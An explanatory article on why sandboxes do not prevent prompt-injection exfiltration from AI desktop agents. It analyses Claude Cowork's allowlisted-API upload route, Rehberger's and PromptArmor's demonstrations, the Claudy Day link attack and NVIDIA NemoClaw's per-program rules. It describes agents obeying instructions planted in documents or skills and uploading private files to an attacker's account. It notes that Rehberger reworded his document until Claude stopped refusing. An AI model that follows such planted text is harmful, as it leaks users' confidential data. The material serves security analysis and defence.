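# Why sandboxes do not stop prompt injection from leaking data out of AI desktop agents

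## What a sandbox controls and what prompt injection does

An AI desktop agent is a language model that works on a person's computer or in their online accounts, where it reads files and messages, runs programs and takes actions such as sending an email. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for office work, and OpenAI's Codex, for programming. An agent with that much access can do damage by mistake, and outsiders can try to mislead it, so vendors usually run at least part of it in a sandbox, a boundary that limits which files, system functions and network addresses a program can reach.

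Outsiders mislead agents mainly by prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into something the model will read and the model follows them as if they came from the user. In published tests, misled agents have sent private data to an attacker (exfiltration) while their sandboxes worked as designed. This can happen because a sandbox controls what a program can access, and a misled agent can leak data using only the access it is allowed.

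### An agent at work

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), a survey of the field, defines an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop on a person's behalf. Bolin (2026) describes this loop for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model first builds a prompt from the vendor's instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing a folder's contents. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back, repeating this until the model replies without requesting another tool call.

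Suppose someone asks a desktop agent to send last month's expenses to the accountant. The model asks for a folder listing, opens the expense sheet, then searches the mailbox for receipts. It reaches the mailbox through a connector, a link to another service, often built on a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Some of the emails it opens are from shops and others are from strangers. By the time it is ready to send anything, the prompt contains the vendor's instructions, the user's request, the expense sheet and all those emails in one continuous text. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so an email the agent read at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the program has condensed the conversation to save space.

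The pieces do carry labels. Bolin lists four roles (system, developer, user, assistant) that indicate how much weight the model should give a message, but nothing forces the model to comply. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely, because a database engine treats commands and stored values differently, and they can specify which is which. A language model has no such distinction. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far. Training and markers can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a stranger's text, but David C thinks it quite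 possible that nothing will ever bring the risk to zero.

### Direct and indirect injection, sources and sinks

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), a post on his software blog, Willison recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection in 2022. The form that matters most for desktop agents is indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email, and so needs no account on the victim's machine. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) described this form and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on applications that the researchers had built for the purpose.

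In direct prompt injection, the instructions arrive in the user's own request. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of course slides, distinguishes direct from indirect injection by whether the attacker controls the prompt itself or something the agent reads later. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, describes how the direct form can happen to an honest user who pastes in a prompt that someone else wrote and that looks like routine work. Some definitions leave this case out. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, describes a third party who slips instructions into the conversation, and compares the trick to phishing. The direct form matters because filters that look for suspicious text in incoming documents can't catch instructions that the user supplied.

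An injection does no harm until the agent acts on it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this with two terms from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as incoming mail. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message, following a link or uploading a file. Once private data leaves through a sink, the damage is final. The UT Austin slides point out that nothing can undo a disclosure, whereas a backup can restore files an agent has deleted.

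### What each kind of sandbox enforces

The sandboxes that vendors put around agents confine the process, meaning the running program, but don't track what its data means or where the data came from.

The lightest kind of sandbox relies on rules that the operating system enforces, through Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes the version in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Commands that the agent runs can change files only in the current working folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each domain against an approved list and asks the user about new ones. The same rules apply to any program that a command starts.

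That coverage improves on checks inside individual tools. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI and found that when the file tool refused to write a file, the write could still go through the shell, the tool for running commands. NVIDIA's AI Red Team explains the general reason in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. An application can inspect a tool call before it runs but can't monitor what happens once another program takes over, while the operating system sits beneath all of these programs.

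A container gives a program its own view of files and network, but the program still runs on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. NVIDIA's team considers both containers and the lighter sandboxes exposed because a flaw in the shared kernel could give an attacker control of the whole machine. gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on the company's servers, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. A virtual machine isolates the program further by simulating a computer with its own operating system, which a program called a hypervisor keeps separate from the real computer. The first version of Claude Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine. The agent could see only a folder the user had picked and Claude's settings folder, and the user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

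Stronger isolation is slower, which partly explains why products differ. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a faster tool of its own, puts startup at about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools and about 300 for a Docker container. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so the difference adds up.

All of these comparisons concern how hard it is for an agent to escape. Moving an agent from an operating-system sandbox into a virtual machine makes escape harder, but does not change what the agent may do with the files and addresses the user has deliberately given it access to.

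A sandbox controls where an agent can send data by using an egress (outbound data) allowlist, which names the permitted destinations, and blocking all others. *The Framing Gap* (2026) compares this with filters that read outgoing content, which have to recognise a secret to stop it. A destination check does not need to recognise the attack or the data, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording the attack or disguising the data. The allowlist stops an attacker whose only collection point is a private server off the list, but it also cuts the agent off from most of the internet.

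Prompt injection can still send data out through addresses on the allowlist. Wang and Zheng call address rules necessary but not sufficient, because a single permitted address may also lead to endpoints that an attacker controls. Anthropic came to a similar view after files left a Claude Cowork virtual machine through an approved address. It now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function that the address offers. The company's earlier post on Claude Code was too general when it said that with sandboxing even a successful injection is "fully isolated". That claim holds for files the agent cannot reach and servers that are not on the list.

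Many products also sandbox only some of the agent's actions. Codex's sandbox applies to its shell tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. Anthropic later moved Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers out of the virtual machine but kept running code inside it. One reason was that the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal because the code was still confined. But a message that the agent sends through a mail connector may not be subject to the rules that restrict its shell commands.

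Data can therefore get out through a flaw in the sandbox, or by a permitted route while the sandbox works as intended. Researchers reported sandbox flaws in 2026 as well, including one that Smalley (2026) covered for the news site The Record in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. A vendor can patch such a flaw. When data leaves by a permitted route, there may be no faulty code to patch, and the rest of the argument concerns that case.

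### Three files, two addresses, six flows

To prepare the expense report properly, the agent has to read the expense sheet, a payroll file that matches names to departments, and a bank statement to check the charges. It also has to connect to the accountant's upload service and a website with exchange rates. So the user, or the vendor on the user's behalf, grants five permissions, three to read and two to connect, and each is reasonable.

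| | Accountant's upload service | Exchange-rate website |
|---|---|---|
| Expense sheet | the flow the user wants | permitted, unwanted |
| Payroll file | permitted, unwanted | permitted, unwanted |
| Bank statement | permitted, unwanted | permitted, unwanted |

The user wants one flow out of six, and the sandbox permits all six. It checks file reads and network connections separately and keeps no record linking them. One rule allows the agent to open the payroll file, and another allows it to connect to the exchange-rate website later. The user would never have agreed to send payroll data to that website, but can't express that restriction with just a list of files and a list of addresses.

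If an agent can read 200 files and contact 10 addresses, there are 210 permissions to review but 2,000 possible flows, because any file could be sent to any address. The actual number of flows is higher, because many customers of an upload service share the same address.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, describes the same limit in general terms: sandboxing controls whether an agent can access information, but not how the agent uses it afterwards. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control the flow of information in every one. The researchers chose the cases and favour flow controls, so the result does not measure how common the problem is, but it does show the same gap in products from several unrelated companies.

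Tighter rules would stop only some of the unwanted flows. Removing access to the bank statement would stop two, but the agent could no longer check the charges. Blocking the exchange-rate website would stop three, but payroll data could still go to the accountant's service. Wang and Zheng propose splitting the task into stages with different sandboxes, so that the stage that reads strangers' text has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that text. This helps, and it uses only ordinary operating-system controls. But somebody has to divide the task in advance, which is awkward when the agent decides its steps as it goes, and the protection then depends on what passes from one stage to the next. A rule about which file may go to which recipient needs a system that labels data and checks the labels before each action, which is the idea of information-flow control.

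### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes how data can leak even when access control works. A customer runs someone else's program and gives it only the data it needs, but the program can still pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He also noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers made much the same point about agents, writing that once a misled agent has sent the data out, the log shows a successful, authorised call.

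Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak data into three groups. It might leave data in storage that the program's owner can read. It might use a covert channel, something never meant to carry information, such as its effect on the load of the machine. Or it might use a legitimate channel, an output it has to produce anyway. His example was the bill for the service, which goes to the owner and could carry hidden information. He thought a strict format for bills would shrink the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An agent's uploads and emails are also legitimate channels, and they can carry whole documents.

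Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson dismissed this rule as "quite impractical", and a desktop agent without mail, web or uploads would be of little use to most people. For legitimate channels he proposed masking, under which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. Masking works for a bill, since the customer can calculate the amount from published prices, but it works badly for an agent because the user would have to fix the exact content of every outgoing message beforehand, which is a good part of the agent's job.

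The fit is also imperfect because Lampson's suspect is the program's owner. In the published attacks on desktop agents, the thief is not the vendor but a stranger who contributed a piece of text.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story in which a user without access to a file overwrites it through a trusted program that has access. The story takes place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing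 records.

No check failed. The compiler did have permission to write in that folder. In Hardy's diagnosis it served two masters, carried some authority from each, and could not express which authority it meant to use for which file. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would have handed over a token for the debugging file, and a user with no token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it. (Hardy's employer had built an operating system on this principle, so he was arguing for his own product, though the story stands up without it.)

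Li and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection as a confused deputy problem in Hardy's original sense, because a stranger's text gets a program to act with authority that it holds from the user. The user's request, a tool's output and a stranger's file all reach the same model, and whatever the model decides to do runs with the user's authority. They write that sandboxes narrow that authority at the agent's boundary but do not create a second level of privilege inside the agent.

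The agent's case is harder than the compiler's, though. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three differences. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt. Its authority comes through a chain of people, programs and services. And the attacker's request arrives as content in a document or email, whereas Hardy's user had to make an explicit request to the compiler. The service that carries out the action at the end of such a chain receives a valid credential and cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

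Hardy's programmers could look at a line of their code and work out which party it acted for. When a model reads forty emails and then uploads a file, no line of code shows whom the upload is for. This is why David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to what that party would have. The rule is good but severe, because an agent that had just opened a stranger's email could no longer read the user's files.

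### The lethal trifecta

In a June 2025 post, Willison turned this into a test that users can apply without knowing operating-system theory. An agent can leak data when it has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He named this combination the lethal trifecta. Untrusted content is the source, external communication is the sink, and private data is what can be stolen. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

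Willison lists seventeen reported cases between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the specific route by which data could leave. He is still concerned because a person who connects tools from different makers can recreate the combination, and no single vendor can prevent that. Even one connector can provide the whole combination. The connector for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments that anyone can write, read private projects, and publish changes.

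The test can show that a leak is possible, but it doesn't measure how likely one is, and OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The result also doesn't depend on how strong the sandbox is. Wang and Zheng, who build sandboxes, write that confining a single process cannot break the combination, because a legitimate step in an agent's work often needs all three parts at once. A mailbox is the clearest example because it contains private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail anywhere.

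## Claude Cowork: files sent out of a virtual machine through an approved address

Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026, at first only for macOS users on its Max plan, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. A user attaches a folder and describes a job, and the agent works through the files to complete it. Two days after the release, a security firm published a demonstration in which Cowork sent a confidential file to a stranger's account. The file left through an address that Cowork had to contact to work, without anything breaking out of the virtual machine around the agent.

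### The first design

Most users of Claude Code are programmers, who can often tell whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic did not expect office workers to be able to tell, so it wanted a boundary for Cowork that was always on and that nobody would loosen by approving exceptions. It chose a full Linux virtual machine, run by the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system.

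In Cowork's first version, the agent loop also ran inside the virtual machine, as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside the machine could exempt a command from the sandbox. In Claude Code, a program with more privileges runs outside the sandbox and controls whether each command is sandboxed. A persuasive prompt injection or a user tired of approval prompts can get that program to run a command unconfined.

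A misled agent could still damage the attached folder. Anthropic accepted this risk and offered ways to limit it, such as attaching a folder as read-only, or allowing reading and writing but not deletion. The agent could not access the user's credentials, which were in the computer's own keychain.

Anthropic published these details only in May, but an outsider found the central one on launch day. Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, describes having Claude Code take the app apart, which turned up Apple's virtualisation software and a custom Linux system. (The wall was not perfect: according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, researchers got out of the local machine in July 2026, and Anthropic closed their report as "informative", though its later default of running Cowork in the cloud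 sidesteps the problem.)

Cowork's egress allowlist included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs send text to Claude and get replies. Cowork needed this access because its agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, while the model runs on Anthropic's servers. Every step of every task therefore required a request to the API.

### Rehberger's report of October 2025

The weakness predates Cowork. In 2025 Anthropic gave network access to the code tool in its Claude chat product, which runs programs in a container on the company's servers. The default setting allowed "package managers only", meaning sites where programmers download ready-made components. *Create and edit files with Claude*, the tool's help page, gives npm, PyPI and GitHub as examples. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, checked the list of permitted addresses and noticed that the first was Anthropic's API.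 He published his findings in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*.

Every request to the API carries a key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. The Files API, which is part of the same service, stores files a customer uploads and lets that customer retrieve them later. Attackers can get accounts and keys too. So approving the address for the product's own traffic to Anthropic also allowed access to a storage service with many customers, much like the accountant's upload service in the expense example.

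In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise an attacker's document. Instructions in the document led Claude to look up the user's most recent conversation, using a new feature for searching past chats, and save it as a file in the sandbox. Claude then ran code that used the attacker's key to upload the file to the attacker's account. The service accepted files of up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could send several.

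The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, but Claude then refused it for a good while. The key in the document seemed especially likely to trigger a refusal. Rehberger eventually found a version that Claude accepted, and he withheld the exact text.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October. An hour later the company closed the ticket as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, arguing that the default network setting was a security vulnerability because it let an attacker take private data out. Anthropic's help page warned that someone could trick Claude into sending information to malicious third parties, but it advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. On 30 October Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope and that a process error had led it to close the report. SecurityWeek's *Claude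 AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* adds that this correction came after he had gone public, and that the outlet had asked Anthropic whether it planned a mitigation.

The classification mattered because a mistake by the model would call for training it to refuse more reliably, while a faulty network setting would call for changing what the sandbox lets through, whatever the model decides. Rehberger proposed changing the sandbox to let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. He also thought it quite possible that other addresses on the default list would allow similar leaks.

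### PromptArmor's test two days after launch

Cowork came out 79 days after Rehberger's report. Its allowlist included Anthropic's API, and nothing checked whose account a request used. Anthropic called it a research preview and warned about prompt injection in the announcement. Its help page told users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files and to monitor it for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask that of non-programmers. PromptArmor, a security vendor, quoted his objection when explaining why it was publishing its own finding.

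PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test in which a user attached a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user then uploaded a document of the kind people find on online forums. It looked like a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for a particular kind of work, but it also contained an attacker's instructions that the user was very unlikely to notice. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude followed the attacker's instructions and uploaded a loan estimate, which contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asked for approval. The attacker could then ask Claude questions about the stolen file.

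Planting the text in a skill makes the test harder for the model than planting it in an ordinary document would. People upload skills because they want Claude to follow them, so a rule to ignore all instructions in uploaded files would also stop legitimate skills from working. But PromptArmor points out that its attack did not depend on using a skill, and that the planted text could also have come from a web page or a connector.

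PromptArmor ran this version on Claude Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models. It then tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it describes as more resilient against injection, in a different scenario. A user building an AI tool uploaded an integration guide with planted instructions, and Opus 4.5 sent customer records to the attacker's account by the same route. Willison had also selected Opus 4.5 when he tried Cowork on launch day, so the attack worked on a model that people would choose for serious work. Both tests are demonstrations and do not measure how often the attack succeeds. The results cannot be carried over to the newer versions of both models that Anthropic has since released.

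Anthropic responded quickly this time. Two days later, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that the company planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and improve how it interacted with the API.

### What the allowlist had permitted

Anthropic summed up the case in its May 2026 account: "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It did not name the outside party that reported the leak, but Willison (2026) recognised the leak as the one he had covered in January and praised the company for documenting its sandboxes in such detail.

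None of the controls stopped the file from being sent out. Claude was allowed to open the loan estimate because the user had attached the folder. The hypervisor isolated the agent from the rest of the computer, but the attack didn't require access to it. The keychain protected the user's credentials, which the attacker didn't need because he had supplied his own API key. The egress proxy allowed the request because Anthropic's API was on its list of approved destinations. It didn't check the key, which determined which account would receive the file.

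This leak led Anthropic to treat an allowlist entry as a capability grant. Cowork needed the API to communicate with the model, but allowing the API's address also allowed uploads to any customer's account, which no Cowork user had asked for. Anthropic had good reason to trust its own service, but that service let strangers upload files and retrieve them. An administrator who reviews an allowlist as a set of capability grants therefore has to check what each address allows, as well as whether the company behind it is trustworthy.

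This is a confused deputy, but it differs slightly from Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a file its user had no authority over. The Cowork attacker was authorized to upload files to his own account, as the key showed, but not to read the victim's folder. The agent had the victim's valid permission to read that folder and combined it with the attacker's valid permission to write to his account.

Two of Anthropic's conclusions need some adjusting. Later in the same post, it writes that its custom allowlist proxy "was the piece that failed", even though the sandbox worked perfectly. Both can be true if the proxy enforced its rule correctly but the rule was too broad. Anthropic also contrasts the proxy with the hypervisor, which did not fail, and concludes that software a company builds itself is usually its weakest layer. But a mature, well-tested proxy with the same allowlist would have let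 the same file through.

Anthropic also writes that defences in the model could not have helped, because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. That explanation fits the company's internal phishing test, where the instructions came from the user, better than it fits this case. Claude repeatedly identified Rehberger's document as suspicious before he found a version that got past it. Detecting some versions is not enough protection when an attacker can keep rewriting the document.

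### The session-token proxy

Anthropic put its fix inside the virtual machine, where a new proxy intercepts every request to Anthropic's API. Each session receives its own token, a temporary credential with narrower rights than the user's login, and the proxy passes on only requests that carry this token. It therefore rejects requests that use a key from a planted document. The proxy also removes a way of asking Anthropic's servers to fetch content from elsewhere, which could have turned the approved address into a relay to unapproved ones.

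Anthropic explains that it did not just add a check on its servers because they receive requests from many customers' programs, and a request from a Cowork machine looks like any other. The machine is the only place where a request can be identified as coming from this user's session and therefore needing this session's token. The fix closely resembles what Rehberger had proposed in October. It changes the network rules, not the model, which supports his view of where the fault lay.

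The fix is thorough for this one address. The proxy now blocks uploads that use the attacker's key, and uploads that use the session's token go to the account of the user who owns the file. The fix covers the rest of the API as well as the Files API. Rehberger's first idea was to leak data through ordinary chat requests to an attacker's account, but those would also need the attacker's key, so the proxy would block them too.

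The method is hard to extend to other addresses, however, because it relies on Anthropic issuing the token, running the service that accepts it and building the machine that holds it. GitHub and the package sites use their own accounts and credentials, so Anthropic has no session token that would separate the user's uploads there from a stranger's. Anthropic could write a rule for each service, but it would have to understand each service's functions and update the rules as the services changed. Rehberger's warning about the other default addresses therefore still applies, although he did not demonstrate a leak through any of them.

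A company can apply a similar check on its own network. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from a vendor that sells help with such products, describes tenant restrictions. The company's network proxy adds a list of approved organisations to each request bound for Anthropic, and Anthropic refuses requests that belong to any other organisation. Harmonic recommends this to stop employees from using personal Claude accounts at work. It should also block requests made with an attacker's key, provided the virtual machine's traffic passes through the proxy. The feature is available only to Enterprise customers and organisations that use Anthropic's developer platform, and it requires the company to decrypt and inspect its own web traffic.

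The fix also protected only Cowork. It was a proxy built into Cowork's virtual machine, whereas the Claude chat product runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers. In March, Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that the same Files API route was usable from the chat product's code tool, where Rehberger had first found it. Luz works for Oasis Security, another vendor. In the Oasis attack, a link opened a new chat with a prompt already filled in, part of which the user could not see. The prompt told Claude to search the user's past conversations for sensitive material and upload what it found to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed the flaw in the links. When Oasis last updated the page on 27 May, seven months after Rehberger's report, it still described the remaining problems, including the upload route, as being addressed.

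### Moving the agent loop out of the machine

By May 2026 Anthropic had moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, so that Claude could keep talking to the user and help diagnose the problem when the virtual machine failed to start. It had also moved out local MCP servers, the small programs that connect Claude to other software on the same computer, because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and updates to it tended to break them. Some also needed to reach things on the real computer, such as a database, so they could never have run inside the virtual machine.

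Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, an October 2026 page for administrators, describes the resulting design and the cloud version that has since become the default. The table compares both with the first design.

| | First design, January 2026 | Later local sessions | Cloud sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | inside the virtual machine | in the desktop app | in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
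| Code that Claude runs | inside the virtual machine | inside the virtual machine | in the same temporary sandbox |
| Claude's own access to local files | through the folders attached to the machine | through the app, which checks its permission rules | through the app, if it is open, with the same kind of check |
| Local MCP servers | inside the virtual machine where possible | on the computer, like other installed programs | on the computer, reached through the app |

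For local sessions, the main change is in the third row. In January, Claude could not open a file outside the attached folders because no such file existed inside the virtual machine. In the later version, the desktop app receives Claude's request to read a file and checks whether the connected-folder rules allow it. The app runs on the real computer and can access far more than those folders. The virtual machine still confines the code that Claude writes and runs, which is the most flexible tool a misled agent can use. But by Anthropic's own lesson about custom components, the change has a drawback, because file reads are now protected by permission checks that Anthropic wrote instead of by a hypervisor that many other products rely on.

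Local MCP servers are even less restricted. They run with the same permissions as any other program the user has installed, so they are not limited to the connected folders. Anthropic leaves it to users and administrators to decide which ones to trust.

Moving the loop out of the virtual machine does help against the January leak, though Anthropic's account does not dwell on this. The loop now contacts the model from outside the machine, so code inside no longer has to, and the vendor can take its own API off the machine's allowlist. That is a firmer fix than allowing calls to the API and filtering them through a proxy. Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, the documentation for its US government version, describes a change of this kind. In older releases of the desktop app, Claude's tools could reach the government service's address even when an administrator had left the allowlist empty.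 In newer releases they cannot.

The routes around the allowlist became more important at the same time. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, updated in November 2026, says the network permissions do not apply to web search, web fetch (the tool that retrieves a page for Claude) or any MCP connection, including the one that operates the Chrome browser. Anthropic's pages are not quite consistent about web fetch. According to the architecture overview, the desktop app applies the organisation's network settings to web fetch in local sessions, and the government version also checks it against the allowlist. The pages are more consistent about connectors. In the government version, connector traffic leaves directly from the desktop app, outside the virtual machine, and the allowlist does not govern it.

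An administrator who switches off network access may therefore still leave a way for data to leak. Anthropic's help page for the code tool states that doing so "eliminates this risk entirely", but a few paragraphs later it notes that MCP integrations can still communicate regardless of the setting. The first statement is correct about the container, but not about the product as a whole.

These other routes have also gained functions since January. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced computer use, a mode in which Claude looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic says on its safety page that no sandbox separates Claude from the screen in this mode, and that Claude can open files outside the connected folders through any app the user has approved. In July Anthropic let its Microsoft 365 connector send email and create files in shared storage, once an organisation's administrators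 enable it. In the government version, the connector always asks the user before it sends anything.

### Sessions in the cloud

On 7 July 2026 Anthropic began running Cowork sessions on its own servers, which let tasks continue after the user closed the laptop. By October this was the default. On the individual plans, only tasks that a user started on the computer before 6 October still run there. Organisations have more choice. Harmonic Security found cloud sessions switched on by default for Team customers and off for Enterprise customers. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* describes a setting that returns new tasks to the local machine, but users of the newer interface, which combines chat and Cowork into one product, do not get it.

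Anthropic creates a new sandbox at the start of each cloud session and destroys it at the end. The agent loop is back inside the sandbox with the code it runs, as in the first design, but the sandbox is now on a server. It cannot reach the user's home or company network. A program that broke out of it would end up on Anthropic's infrastructure, not on the user's computer. When a task needs a local file, the request goes through the desktop app, which checks it against the folders the user has connected.

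Anthropic also moved the check on outgoing traffic. The session-token proxy of early 2026 ran inside the virtual machine, but all traffic from a cloud sandbox passes through a proxy outside it, which nothing inside can reconfigure or avoid. Anthropic had said that only two of the first design's six isolation mechanisms were enforced outside the machine's kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control there. Putting the proxy outside is therefore a real improvement against an agent that tampers with its surroundings.

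It would have made little difference to the January leak, because the agent did not tamper with anything. The Anthropic overview describes the outer proxy as restricting traffic to destinations on the allowlist, and cloud sessions take that list from the same network setting as local ones. If an address on the list accepts uploads from many customers, the file could again go to someone else's account. The surest protection against this is to allow no network access, which is the default for Enterprise organisations, but that covers only data that leaves the sandbox directly.

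Connector tokens, the credentials that let Claude into a mailbox or a document store, never enter the cloud sandbox. When Claude searches the mail, Anthropic's servers make the call with a token that the agent cannot see, so the agent cannot leak it and an attacker cannot use it later from somewhere else. The few credentials that the sandbox does hold expire within hours. But a misled agent does not need to steal the mailbox token if it can ask the connector to send a message, because the connector attaches the token. Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine had the same limit in January.

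Anthropic now states on its safety page that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but "doesn't limit what Claude reads or does". A cloud session can still read email and documents through connected apps and act through those apps. Anthropic also repeats, almost word for word, its launch-week advice to keep financial documents away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. The second piece of advice has become harder to follow because scheduled tasks now run in the cloud while the user is away, and Anthropic notes that nobody can monitor those in real time.

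The move also reduces privacy and control. Anthropic's servers process any local files that a cloud session opens, and Harmonic warns companies that the policies they install on employees' computers do not apply to a session that runs elsewhere. But those policies still govern the desktop app, so they limit what a cloud session can fetch from the computer.

### What security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs running on their computers for signs of an intrusion. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why this software could not monitor what the agent was doing. The virtual machine that confined Claude also blocked the security software from inspecting its activity, so Cowork appeared only as a single hypervisor process. The software cannot monitor cloud sessions at all, because they run on someone else's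 hardware.

Anthropic has responded by supplying records. At first, administrators could only retrieve event logs after the fact, which the company conceded was not the same as live monitoring. According to Harmonic Security, Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full transcripts of Cowork sessions since late August 2026. The government version exports less by default. It reports which tool ran, through which connector, for how long and whether the user approved it, but it records content only if an administrator turns that on. According to Anthropic's documentation, that version also has no built-in point where software could inspect outgoing content.

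Live monitoring might not have caught the January upload, because normal Cowork sessions also connected to Anthropic's API routinely. A monitor inside the virtual machine would have recorded a program opening a file in the attached folder and then sending data to an approved address, and many legitimate tasks involve both. A transcript is more useful because it can show which document Claude read just before the upload, but by the time an investigator reads it, the attacker already has the file.

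## NVIDIA NemoClaw: network rules for each program

Cowork's allowlist applied to the whole virtual machine, so every program inside could use every address on the list. NVIDIA's NemoClaw sandbox instead opens each address only to named programs. NVIDIA built it for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously, writes and executes code, reads the user's files and can take instructions through chat services such as Telegram and Discord. In April 2026 a security firm got data out of the sandbox without breaking any of its rules.

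NVIDIA (2026) describes NemoClaw as a "reference stack", a ready-made combination of software for running OpenClaw more safely. NemoClaw sets up the agent and its default rules. A separate NVIDIA program, OpenShell, runs the agent in a container and enforces the rules. NVIDIA released NemoClaw as an early preview on 16 March 2026 and warned that it was not ready for production use.

### Matching the program as well as the address

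OpenShell sends all of the sandbox's network traffic through a proxy. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy refuses a connection unless a single entry in its policy matches the destination, the port and the program making the call. An entry might let git, a tool for managing versions of code, connect to GitHub. That entry would not let another program reach GitHub or let git reach another site.

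A program could report a false name, so the proxy gets its identity from the kernel, which tracks the file each process is running. The proxy also fingerprints that file at the first connection and refuses later connections if the file has changed, so an attacker can't replace git with a different program during a session.

Entries can also limit what a program does once it has connected. If inspection is on, the proxy reads each web request and can, for example, let a program fetch pages but not post anything, or use only certain paths on a site. Otherwise, it forwards whatever the program sends. Even with inspection on, OpenShell logs requests that break these finer rules but still forwards them unless the operator switches to enforcement.

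NVIDIA's security guide, *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*, explains why each allowed host should be tied to specific programs. Otherwise, a misled agent could write a short script and send data to any host on the list, including one that the operator had opened only for git. The proxy refuses such a script when the rule is in place. This could have stopped the upload in Rehberger's demonstration, where code that Claude ran contacted Anthropic's API, as long as the code did not inherit permission from the program that started it. NVIDIA's promotional page, *Which open-source agent sandbox enforces per-binary network allowlists to prevent data exfiltration?* (2026), describes a different benefit, that a program with access to GitHub cannot use it to send files to another host, but a plain allowlist already prevents that.

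The pairing would also remove some of the unwanted flows in the expense example. If only the accountant's upload program may contact the accountant's service, a planted script cannot send the payroll file there. The upload program still can, because the rule does not restrict which file it sends.

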